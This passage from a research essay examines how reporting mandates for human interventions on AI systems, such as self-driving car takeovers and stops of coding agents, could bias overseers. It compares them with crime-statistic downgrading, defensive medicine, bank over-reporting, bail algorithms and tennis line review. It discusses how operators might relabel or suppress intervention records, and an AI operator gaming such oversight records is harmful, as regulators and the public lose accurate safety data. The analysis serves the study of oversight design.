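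The size of the penalty differs too. New York counted deaths and published doctors' results by name, whereas California's form did not name the test driver, and most takeovers hurt nobody. Doctors can also be sued for failing to treat, which pushes them toward treating. The five-point gap in PCI rates is therefore evidence of the direction of the pressure on overseers, but not of how many takeovers a mandate would suppress.

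One proposed remedy in heart medicine would be harder to apply to AI. Singh and colleagues mention proposals to publish results by disease instead of by procedure, so that a hospital's figures would cover all its heart attack patients, treated or not. Denying a patient the procedure would then no longer keep a death out of the figures. Hospitals can report this way because they have a list of everyone they admitted, whereas California's takeover reports came with no list of the times a driver considered taking the wheel and decided to wait.

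## Crime statistics downgraded under performance targets

A police officer who records a burglary as "criminal damage" changes only the record, at least at first, whereas a doctor who turns away a heart patient changes what happens to that patient. Police statistics are therefore a good place to study relabelling, because a published count can fall without any change in how people on the street behave.

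Many police forces publish counts of certain crimes and judge local commanders by them. The commanders' own officers write the reports behind those counts.

### How a burglary becomes criminal damage

Suppose a woman in an English town comes home to find her back door kicked in and her jewellery drawer open, but nothing missing. Somebody entered her house to steal, which is burglary even if they left with nothing. Her police district has a target of cutting burglary by 10%. Her report passes through several hands before it affects that target:

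| Step | What should happen | How the burglary can shrink or vanish |
|---|---|---|
| She phones the police | The call handler logs a reported crime | The handler logs a "suspicious incident" and nobody opens a crime record |
| An officer visits | The officer records a burglary | The officer notes that nothing is missing and records criminal damage to a door |
| A supervisor reviews the report | The supervisor compares the category with the officer's account | The supervisor approves the wrong category, or asks the officer to change the right one |
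| The police learn more | They cancel the record only if evidence shows there was no crime | They cancel it because she has stopped answering calls |
| The force publishes its figures | The case counts towards the burglary target | The case appears under criminal damage, or nowhere |

Most of these changes can also be legitimate. If camera footage shows that a drunk neighbour broke the door but never went in, criminal damage is the right category.

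If the district had 400 burglaries and 1,500 cases of criminal damage both last year and this year, its officers could meet the target by recording one burglary in ten as criminal damage. Recorded burglaries would fall to 360, and recorded criminal damage would rise by less than 3%, which few people would notice. Total recorded crime wouldn't change, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the misrecording.

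### What auditors found in England and Wales

Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) carried out the largest audit of this process, *Crime Recording* (2014). Inspectors checked whether the 43 police forces in England and Wales had recorded a sample of 6,880 crimes reported to them. The forces had failed to record 19%, which implies more than 800,000 unrecorded crimes a year. They had failed to record 26% of sexual offences and 33% of violent offences.

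The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 in rape cases. But they found that the police had correctly categorized 96% of the records they checked.

Misclassification, as in the burglary example, was much rarer in this audit than failure to record a crime at all. Of every 100 crimes people reported, 19 were never recorded and about three were put in the wrong category. Anyone who checked only the categories of existing records would have concluded that the system worked well.

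The audit does not show that the police left those crimes out on purpose. HMIC looked for hard evidence of dishonest manipulation but found relatively little, and blamed mainly poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. Officers made many allegations in an online survey, but none came forward with firm evidence. The survey covered more than 17,000 police officers and staff, according to the trade magazine Public Sector Executive. Among those who made recording decisions, 39% reported performance and other pressures. Several forces admitted to the inspectors that chasing targets had distorted their records in the past.

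Inspectors examined 1,159 decisions not to record a crime and found no good reason for almost a quarter of them, according to the criminal justice writer Russell Webster. These unexplained cases were disproportionately burglary and criminal damage. Pressure from burglary targets could explain this, but so could officers taking property crime less seriously than assault.

The House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee found strong evidence that the police under-recorded crime, according to UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014). Professional Security reported that the committee also concluded that numerical targets create perverse incentives to mis-record crime, and that the attitudes behind mis-recording had become ingrained even among senior officers. By then the UK Statistics Authority had withdrawn the "National Statistics" quality mark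 from police figures. The Police Foundation's *How should we use police targets?* argues that a small number of targets can still improve policing if forces use them carefully.

The committee and the inspectors disagree less than they seem to, because the committee was describing an incentive and the inspectors were looking for proof that particular people had acted on it. An officer who only partly knows the rules and has a target to meet may settle every doubtful case in the way that helps meet it without deciding to cheat, and an auditor would then find errors but no evidence of dishonesty.

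Later inspections estimated that the police record about 92% of reported crimes, up from just over 80% in 2014. That improvement would raise the published total by about 15% with no increase in crime. Recorded violence more than doubled between 2014 and 2020, but the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a sample of people about crimes they have experienced, showed no comparable rise. The Office for National Statistics attributed much of the increase to better recording, though the police had also begun to count more kinds of offence as violence.

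When a force began recording crime more honestly, its published total rose and its area looked more dangerous. Recorded crime can also fall because the police record a smaller share of offences. If the share they fail to record rises from 10% to 19% while actual crime stays the same, recorded crime falls by a tenth. If that share is 19% every year, the published total is too low but its trend is still right.

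### CompStat and the New York surveys

In the early 1990s, New York's police department introduced CompStat, a system that used crime figures to hold local commanders to account. Commanders had to explain rising numbers to their superiors at regular meetings. Washington's police began adopting elements of the system in 2002, according to *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026).

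John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and Eli Silverman, a criminologist, surveyed retired officers about the effects of this pressure. In their first survey, in 2008, more than 100 of the nearly 500 retired captains and more senior officers who responded said that pressure to reduce crime had led some supervisors and commanders to manipulate the figures. A 2012 survey of nearly 2,000 retired officers of all ranks also found widespread accounts of manipulation.

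These officers knew the department from the inside and no longer had careers to protect. But officers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and a hundred of them could have been describing the same few notorious precincts. A survey like this can't measure how many reports were changed. The department replied that its own regular audits found errors in only about 1.5% of reports, and that outside researchers had judged its figures reliable.

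After whistleblowers came forward, the department commissioned an independent review from a committee of former federal prosecutors. In its 2013 report, the committee took the audits seriously but found that misclassified reports could appreciably affect some crime rates. It also found that the pattern of errors lent some support to claims that certain precincts routinely downgraded particular offences.

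A 1.5% error rate can matter if nearly all the errors are in the same direction, since a city may celebrate a 2% fall in crime. It matters less if the same errors occurred the year before. An audit of filed reports also can't catch an officer who talks a victim out of filing one, and most of the missing crimes in England were lost at that first step.

### The Washington investigations

In August 2025 President Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, put its police under federal control for a month and accused them of faking a fall in crime. Several investigations followed, and most of the people running them had a stake in the result. House Republicans and the city's chief federal prosecutor, Jeanine Pirro, a Trump appointee, were examining figures that weakened Trump's case for intervening. House Democrats were defending the city's right to govern itself, and the mayor, Muriel Bowser,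 her own record. TribLive reported that before the dispute, Pirro's predecessor had cited the same police data to show that violent crime had fallen by 25% under Trump.

Washington's police publish a daily count of nine kinds of serious offence. *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, is based on interviews with eight current and former district commanders. One commander described a typical case: somebody came home to an open door and a missing television, and an officer recorded an unlawful entry and a theft, although the account read like a burglary. The commander said "maybe my burglaries are down now", because unlawful entry is not one of the nine published categories.

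Another commander had reported a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon. An executive assistant chief sent word that it was "endangerment with a firearm". The public count includes the first offense but not the second. The police chief, Pamela Smith, required commanders to brief their superiors on such cases before anyone assigned a category. Commanders also testified that Smith humiliated those whose crime numbers rose, and that they feared transfer.

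House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025), in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks*, quoted the same commanders to support the opposite conclusion. One who feared a transfer if crime rose had also said they felt no pressure to downgrade offences. The commander who described the missing television pointed out that hiding crime would leave the district with fewer officers, because the department sends them where the figures are high. Both statements can be true, since a commander may fear a high figure but leave it unchanged because it brings staff the district needs. The Republicans have not released the full transcripts, so outsiders can't check either side's choice of quotations.

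The records are less dramatic than the testimony. Pirro's office reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. Fox News reported that Pirro announced a significant number of misclassified reports had made crime look lower than it was, but that the conduct was not criminal. According to the Democrats, a leaked draft identified only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon, and ten aggravated assaults that should have been. If the Democrats' account is accurate, the commander's story about the shooting may still be true, but the federal review did not find many cases like it.

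The clearest evidence of deliberate relabelling comes from an earlier period. In April 2018 a police official asked a captain to find "a solution for the theft problem" in one district, according to court records cited by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet. The solution was to record thefts as "taking property without right". A lieutenant who helped devise it acknowledged that they chose this category because the city's crime report did not track it. In March 2019 another captain emailed officers asking them to reclassify minor thefts. An email written at the time is much better evidence than a recollection years later, but this one concerns minor thefts in one district.

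In December 2025, Bowser asked the city's inspector general to investigate. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General examined how easily someone could have changed past figures, but did not test whether those figures were accurate. Until 2013, a unit outside the patrol chain of command compared each report's category with the officer's account and could send the report back. The department disbanded the unit and never replaced it. Authorised users could change the category of an approved report without a second approval or notice to the reporting officer. The software logged every edit, but nobody routinely read the logs.

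In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to file three calls under one case number. The supervisor believed they were one event, but they were three separate burglaries. The police corrected the record only because the dispatcher asked about it. Washington's published count includes one offence per incident, so the mistake would have left out two burglaries.

Interviewees also told the inspector general's staff that supervisors had sometimes influenced how crimes were classified to match the trends they wanted. But Fields (2026) noted in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* that the inspection did not establish fraud or intent. The department accepted all five recommendations.

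The evidence supports the allegation that Washington's police misclassified crimes, sometimes deliberately, and that commanders were under heavy pressure over the published categories, but not the claim that the fall in crime was invented. Homicides, which are hard to hide, have dropped every year since 2023, and police officers and other close observers generally accept that the city became much safer, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*. Real improvement and relabelling probably both lowered the published count, which can't show how much each contributed.

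### Choosing the category of an intervention

Much like a police district, the operator of an AI system files the report, chooses the category, and is judged by the result. If it logs a safety takeover as one made for passenger comfort, the count falls without any change in what drivers do, as probably happened when Apple narrowed its definition of a disengagement in California.

Suppression and relabelling therefore need different checks. An investigator looking for drivers who waited too long has to look for takeovers that never happened. Relabelled takeovers can be found by comparing a sample of the descriptions with their categories, as Washington's old review unit did. Finding events that nobody reported requires a second source. The inspector general wanted Washington's police to compare emergency calls with the crime reports that followed. The department declined, arguing that call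 operators aren't trained in criminal law and that an officer at the scene will often reach a different conclusion. This is a fair reason not to treat every mismatch as an error, but it doesn't justify ignoring the calls that produced no report.

AI operators' incident classifications could be easier to check than those of the police. After a burglary, the police may have little more than the victim's account and an officer's summary of it. A self-driving car can store its speed, steering and camera footage, and a coding agent can store every command it ran. If an operator records a takeover as routine when the car was heading for a pedestrian, someone outside the company who has access to the log can see the discrepancy.

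Even a complete log won't settle every case, because it records that the driver took the wheel but not what the driver feared would happen. Interventions also lack a safeguard that crime records have. A burglary victim knows about the burglary and can complain if it goes missing from police records, whereas a pedestrian whom the car didn't hit usually doesn't know there was anything to report.

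## Defensive medicine and excessive reporting

Test drivers, heart doctors and police commanders all had reasons to keep a published number low, but people who may be blamed for doing nothing have a reason to intervene more. A doctor who sends a patient with a headache home without a scan may face a lawsuit if the patient turns out to have a tumour, but few patients sue over a scan that found nothing. *Defensive medicine*, the best-studied parallel to defensive intervention, is care that departs from good practice mainly because the doctor fears a lawsuit.

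Research on defensive medicine concerns liability, not public disclosure. A lawsuit follows harm to one patient, whereas a reporting mandate may cover thousands of events that hurt nobody. The medical studies can show how people behave when they fear blame for inaction, but not how much of that fear a published report would cause.

### Extra tests and avoided patients

"Positive" defensive medicine means adding tests, referrals or procedures that the patient doesn't need. "Negative" defensive medicine means avoiding risky procedures or patients, as some heart doctors seem to have done under public report cards. Avoidance can be more dangerous. *Defensive medicine among neurosurgeons in the Netherlands* reports that at least two people in one Pennsylvania county died in ambulances on the way to a hospital an hour away. The nearer hospital had no surgeons for head injuries, and the article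 attributes the lack of surgeons to the local legal climate.

An overseer who pauses a coding agent and asks a colleague to check a plainly harmless command is acting much like a doctor who orders a needless scan. With AI systems, avoidance is more often the operator's decision. A bus company might drop a difficult roundabout from a self-driving route, or a hospital might switch off its diagnostic software for the sickest patients, who could benefit most from it. These decisions produce no interventions to count. They may also be sensible, since some systems are unreliable in hard cases.

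### What doctors say

The best-known survey took place in Pennsylvania in May 2003. David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues questioned doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits, including neurosurgery and obstetrics, and 824 of them (65%) replied. Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* reports that 93% said they practised defensive medicine and 92% said they ordered extra tests, procedures or consultations. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had used imaging without a clinical need. The survey also found that 42% of the doctors had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or turning away patients with complex problems.

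According to *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon*, Studdert chose Pennsylvania because lawsuits and rising premiums had hit it particularly hard. Several insurers had just left the state. Doctors elsewhere, or in specialties that are sued less often, would probably have given lower figures. Doctors angry about their premiums also had a motive to exaggerate.

Asking doctors about particular decisions gives a better idea of scale. HealthExec's *Study: 'Defensive medicine' represents small portion of medical costs* reported that 36 doctors at three hospitals rated 4,215 of their own orders and judged 28% to be at least partly defensive. "Partly defensive" is a broad category that includes, for example, a blood test the doctor would have ordered anyway.

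### What measured spending shows

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied what doctors did instead of asking them. They used records for elderly Medicare patients hospitalized with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Some states had recently passed laws limiting liability, for instance by capping the damages a court could award, and they compared trends in hospital spending and patient outcomes in those states with trends elsewhere. Direct limits on liability reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

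The extra care had a small benefit. *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler, 1999) estimates that it cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. The savings were larger for patients with milder heart disease, perhaps because doctors have more discretion when the need for intensive treatment is less obvious.

The US military health system provides a sharper test because active-duty personnel can't sue over treatment at a military hospital but can sue over treatment at a civilian one. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared active-duty patients in the two kinds of hospital. Military and civilian hospitals might differ for other reasons, so they subtracted the difference they found for families and retirees, who can sue in either place. As a further check, they looked at closures of base hospitals, which moved many service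 members from doctors they couldn't sue to doctors they could.

Both methods showed that patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care, with no sign that they fared worse. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) adds that these patients had 22% less diagnostic testing. The records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Military doctors are more likely to be salaried than other doctors, and service members are healthier than most patients, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

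The figures of 93% of doctors and 5% of care are consistent, because a surgeon who orders one needless scan a month counts as a defensive doctor in Studdert's survey but barely affects hospital spending. *Malpractice claim fears and the costs of treating Medicare patients* gives a much higher estimate, 8% to 20% of costs, but it relies on a correlation between doctors' fears and their spending. Doctors who worry a lot may order more tests for other reasons.

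Recent work has found smaller effects from damage caps. *How Do Changes in Medical Malpractice Liability Laws Affect Health Care Spending* (Stockley, 2019), an analysis for the Congressional Budget Office, estimated that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce spending by about 1% for privately insured patients and some of those on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. The effect on Medicare spending was uncertain, and some estimates showed a small increase. One reason may be that doctors who fear lawsuits less order fewer protective tests but also take on riskier patients. Total spending could then stay flat while both kinds of defensive medicine declined. An AI operator's intervention count could be just as uninformative if its overseers intervened more readily while its managers moved the system to easier work.

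Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence. They concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce overall care and spending, generally without worse results for patients, which implies that some of the lost care was defensive. But they found no clear effect on diagnostic tests, which is odd because needless tests are the standard example of defensive medicine and fell sharply in the military study. A possible explanation is that immunity spares the doctor both the lawsuit and the payout, while a cap only reduces the payout, which an insurer usually covers.

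### Fear of blame without a financial cost

*Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025), which linked insurance claims to malpractice suits in one Chinese city, supports that explanation. After a suit, doctors rejected more high-risk patients, operated less and ordered more tests, and their patients did no better. Doctors in departments that the suit didn't name changed their behaviour too. They reacted about as strongly when the hospital won as when it lost, and far more strongly when somebody attacked a colleague. Fang and colleagues conclude that the main cause was psychological, not financial. The effect faded within ten weeks.

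American doctors who worried more about lawsuits sent more patients with chest pain to the emergency department, according to I.M. Matters' *Fear of malpractice suits prompts more tests, emergency department referrals* (2013). Objective measures of legal risk in their states, such as whether damages were capped, had no consistent relationship with referrals.

This finding probably carries over best to AI oversight. If fear of blame is enough to make people act defensively, a published report that embarrasses an overseer could cause defensive interventions without any lawsuit, and an employer's promise to pay the legal bills wouldn't prevent them. After a widely reported crash, test drivers at other companies might take over more often for a few weeks because they are nervous, and someone reading their reports could wrongly conclude that the cars had gotten worse. The percentages from medicine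 don't carry over, because a doctor can order a test and wait for the result, while a driver has only a second or two to act.

How accurately people assign blame also matters. Kessler cites research in which only one in 15 patients injured through negligence received compensation, while five sixths of the cases that did end in compensation showed no evidence of negligence. Good judgement gives doctors little protection under such a system, so they are tempted to look thorough instead. The USC Schaeffer Center found that doctors who spent more faced fewer suits, though it called the result inconclusive because the extra care may also have prevented some harm. An overseer whose managers judge every decision by its outcome faces a similar temptation to stop the AI system, because stopping it is the visible way to show caution.

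### Banks that report too much

An operator can also file too many reports. American banks must send the government a *suspicious activity report* when a transaction looks like money laundering. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be criminal, but it does not fine banks for reporting innocent customers. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models the effect of raising the fine for not reporting.

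In the model, a bank checks a transfer and sees either a strong or a weak sign of laundering. It can't fit everything it knows into a short report, so investigators learn only whether it filed one. Suppose that ten of a bank's 1,000 transfers are criminal and that its checks are right 90% of the time. It sees strong signs in nine of the criminal transfers and in 99 of the 990 legal ones. It sees weak signs in the other 892, one of which is criminal. Filing a report costs $100, and investigators catch one in ten of the criminal transfers that the bank doesn't report.

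The bank files a report when the expected fine for not filing exceeds $100. A transfer with strong signs of crime has a one-in-12 chance of being criminal, and the bank has a one-in-ten chance of being fined if it doesn't report a criminal transfer. It therefore reports such transfers once the fine exceeds 12 × 10 × $100, or $12,000. A transfer that looks innocent has a one-in-892 chance of being criminal, so the bank reports it only once the fine exceeds $892,000.

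| Fine | Reports | Criminal transfers reported | Share of reports that are criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $12,000 | 0 | 0 | – |
| $12,000 to $892,000 | 108 | 9 | 8.3% |
| Above $892,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

If investigators have time for 108 reports, the middle fine lets them find nine criminal transfers. The highest fine lets them find about one, which is no better than choosing transfers at random. (The example ignores the cost of checking transfers, which would raise the lowest fine that works.)

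Takáts concludes that fines should fall when investigators work harder, because the bank is then more likely to pay one. If investigators caught one in five unreported transfers in the example, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $446,000. Cheaper reports also lower the threshold. If a report cost $10 instead of $100, the bank would report everything once the fine passed $89,200. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry as a whole. AI companies could soon face a similar problem, since software can fill in an incident form for almost nothing.

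American figures from the period fit the theory fairly well. The annual number of reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions rose by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which receives the reports, complained in 2005 that banks were filing them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

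That complaint is better evidence of defensive reporting than the prosecution figures. The agency did not begin fining institutions for failing to report until 2002, three years after prosecutions peaked, although other penalties had been rising since 1996. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

Italian evidence is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, tracked banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks then filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Takáts's model allows for this, because pressure improves reporting until it becomes excessive. Unlike a fine, an inspection can also show a bank which transfers it should have reported.

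Takáts thinks product warnings have the same problem, because companies that fear lawsuits warn about everything and customers stop reading. Customers could also stop reading data breach notices if companies faced heavy penalties for silence and none for alerting them to trivial losses.

### An overseer blamed only for missed harm

If a company dismisses any overseer who lets a coding agent run a harmful command but ignores needless stops, the threshold formula has a large penalty for inaction and a reporting penalty of zero. Overseers will then stop the agent over even slight doubts. Each stop wastes a few minutes of work, and the stops may soon use up all the time the agent saves the company. The overseer doesn't bear that loss, much as a doctor and an insured patient bear little of the cost of an extra scan.

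Constant stops can also make the system less safe. Suppose ten in every 1,000 commands are dangerous. If overseers refer only suspicious commands to a senior engineer, they pass on nine of the ten, and the engineer has time to catch all nine. If they refer all 1,000, the engineer sees the tenth as well but has far less time for each command. If the engineer then misses more than one of the ten, the company catches fewer than before. Users of Anthropic's coding agent showed fatigue when they had to approve every command.

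A regulator that receives reports of every trivial AI incident could end up in the engineer's position. It would have one advantage over the investigators in Takáts's model, because operators can attach logs and video that show how serious an event was, but someone would still have to review that evidence or build software that sorts it reliably.

### When stopping too often is the cheaper mistake

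Many needless stops can be justified when the possible harm is severe. If a pause delays work by five minutes and losing a customer database would set it back 500 hours, pausing saves time on average whenever the chance of losing the database is above one in 6,000. An overseer who stopped the agent needlessly 5,000 times and then prevented the loss would still have saved time overall. The argument is stronger still when the harm is irreversible, such as a pedestrian's death, because an overseer can restart an agent after a needless pause.

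This reasoning is strongest when the stop itself prevents the harm, as with a car's brakes, which work as well after a hundred false alarms as after none. The reasoning is weaker when a stop only alerts somebody else, who may have learned to ignore the alerts. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a car that halts in a traffic lane may block an ambulance.

The calculation should also include the harm the system would have prevented. If a hospital switches off its sepsis software because of one bad alert, some patients may wait an extra hour for treatment, and their cases are unlikely to appear in any incident report.

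## Judges, doctors and umpires checked against a machine

A lawyer suing over a missed tumour has to argue that a careful doctor would have noticed it, which is easier if software flagged the tumour and the doctor dismissed the alert. Many decisions now leave similar evidence of whether a person disagreed with a machine. American judges see a risk score when they set bail, radiologists read scans that software has also analysed, and in tennis and baseball a camera system can overturn an official's call in front of the crowd. An overseer who intervenes on an AI system also disagrees with a machine, and a reporting mandate keeps a record of the disagreement.

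### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge, who takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. The state has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. From March 2011 to mid-2013, it used a checklist worth up to 24 points, most of them for criminal history. A score of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate, and 14 or more was high.

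In June 2011 a new law required judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call. The law required written reasons only in certain cases. Under Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), most defendants earn $100 towards their bail for each day in jail, and a judge who refuses to release someone under this rule must explain why in a written order. Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) also require written reasons for refusing to release certain drug defendants who might get probation if convicted. In other cases, according to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), a judge who departed from the recommendation only had to say a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk".

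Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

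Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, while Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation, using about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Judges could hear a defendant's risk level before and after the law, but the recommendation was new and applied only to low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The share of these defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

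Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off of 14 points, who posed nearly the same risk. Those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the law, and 12.7 percentage points more likely afterwards. Some judges were not told the risk level before the law, so part of the increase could have come from learning it rather than from the recommendation. Allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to waive money bail in these borderline cases.

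The most revealing cases involved people with a minor charge and no risk factors. The label "low risk" gave the judge almost no new information about them, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. Albright argues that the recommendation changed the consequences of a mistake for the judge. Releasing someone looks like a mistake if that person is arrested again, but nobody can ever show that keeping the person in jail was wrong. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature. Albright cites reports of New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to let people go.

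The results fit that explanation but don't prove it. The statute said judges "shall" release these defendants, so some judges may have been obeying the law. Albright's data also end in 2013, and the theory doesn't easily explain the fading that Stevenson found, because the legislature's recommendation should have given judges as much cover in 2016 as in 2011. Judges may have complied with a new rule at first and then learned that ignoring it had few consequences.

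Elections test the effect of public scrutiny more directly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate at which defendants were rearrested or missed court hardly changed. Detention is also harder to prove wrong than release, so the judges may have been trying to avoid a headline about a released defendant rather than a record of disagreeing with the algorithm.

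Judges defer to the scores only in some kinds of case. The sociologist Sino Esthappan examined how judges use them in pretrial hearings in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). According to the summary in TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), judges often deferred when they thought a charge stemmed from poverty or addiction, because a mistake would do their reputation little harm.

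### Disagreeing with software that was right

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might treat a radiologist who disagreed with AI, in a randomised study published in May 2025. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Depending on the version, the radiologist had worked without AI, with AI that also missed the abnormality, or with AI that caught it. Some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

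In one comparison, 72.9% of mock jurors sided against the radiologist when the software had caught what the radiologist missed. Mock jurors were more lenient when the software had missed it too. But the podcast Code & Cure noted that agreeing with mistaken software gave the radiologist little protection. In *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein told Brown University that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for radiologists than missing it "with no AI in the first place".

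AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reported that jurors were less severe when they knew the software's error rates. That might be reasonable. Suppose software flags 100 scans and only ten contain a bleed. A radiologist rightly dismisses 88 of the 90 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one real bleed. Only the mistake ends up in court, where the ignored alert looks damning. If jurors hear that nine in ten alerts were false, they can see why a competent radiologist might have dismissed this one.

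The same team published a follow-up in 2026. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reported that nearly 300 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed that caused irreversible damage. Nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, although the mistake and the harm were identical. AJMC (2026) cautioned that the result might not predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a second review would help when the software also misses the abnormality.

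These experiments measured blame but did not test how radiologists act when they expect it. Radiologists who know about the results might accept more of the software's alerts, including false ones, or read more scans twice. The evidence on defensive medicine makes some such response likely, but gives no reason to expect a large one.

Agreeing with a recommendation seems to have protected Kentucky's judges from blame, while the mock jurors mainly punished disagreement. In both cases, agreeing with the machine is the safer choice for the person. If the overseer can say that the system showed no sign of trouble, agreement reduces *q*, the penalty in the threshold formula for waiting when harm follows. In the earlier example, a *q* of 100 offset the reporting penalty and kept the threshold at 0.05. If agreement halves *q*, the threshold rises to about 0.067. If it removes *q* entirely, the threshold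 doubles to 0.10.

Deferring to a machine may give an AI overseer less protection from blame than it gives a judge, because the overseer's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. A test driver who fails to intervene, for example, can hardly defend that by saying the car showed no sign of uncertainty.

### Stopping play in tennis

Tennis shows how officials behave when a machine can expose their mistakes within seconds. Professional tournaments began using Hawk-Eye to review calls in 2006. Its cameras track the ball, and a player who disputes a call can have the landing point shown on a large screen. Each player gets two or three challenges a set and loses one only if it fails.

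*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 men's matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played once they could. Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments in the earlier period, so the researchers could judge officials' original calls by the same standard in both periods, including calls that nobody challenged.

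Under review, officials became more reluctant to call close balls out. They had wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line (less than a third of a ball's width), and that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

Officials had good reason to fear wrongly calling a ball out more than missing a ball that landed out. When they miss an out ball, a successful challenge normally settles who won the point. A wrong out call stops a rally that can't be resumed, so the chair umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it, depending on whether the player could have returned the ball. The players may dispute that decision, just after the crowd has seen the officials get a call wrong.

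Under review, players got 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls overturned, but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. Officials still shifted towards mistaken "in" calls, presumably because having those exposed was less unpleasant. If they had only wanted fewer reversals, they would have shifted towards "out" calls.

Calling a ball out resembles an intervention because it stops play that would otherwise continue. The tennis study is therefore some of the closest evidence that fear of public correction can make people more reluctant to stop things. But a mistaken "in" call loses a player a point, while a missed intervention can lead to a death, which should make an overseer more willing to stop. Tennis officials also faced public correction for both kinds of mistake, whereas a mandate that counts only interventions would expose only the decision to stop.

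Review did not clearly make the officials more accurate. Their overall error rate on balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could explain. On serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. These calls are among the fastest and hardest in the game, so officials may not have been able to improve much by concentrating harder.

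The study's main weakness is that different tournaments adopted review at different times. When Almog and colleagues restricted the comparison to tournaments they could observe both with and without review, the shift towards "in" calls was smaller and could have been due to chance. Evidence from within matches supports their interpretation, though. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, officials became less likely to repeat that kind of mistake, and the response was stronger after a wrong "out" call.

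Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026, which lets batters, pitchers and catchers challenge an umpire's call on whether a pitch crossed the strike zone. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,447 challenges, of which 53.6% succeeded. After an overturned call, umpires adjusted their later calls near the same edge of the zone, but the adjustment did not consistently last until the next game. Over the season, their calls moved closer to the automated zone than earlier trends would have predicted. The league had also changed the definition of the zone, so exposure to the system may not have caused all of that movement.

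### When people hide their reliance on AI

Visibility can also make people rely less on the machine, as it did in the picture-sorting experiment described earlier. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) used the same task with 450 freelance workers competing for another job at double the pay. All of them knew that their evaluator would see their accuracy, and some knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

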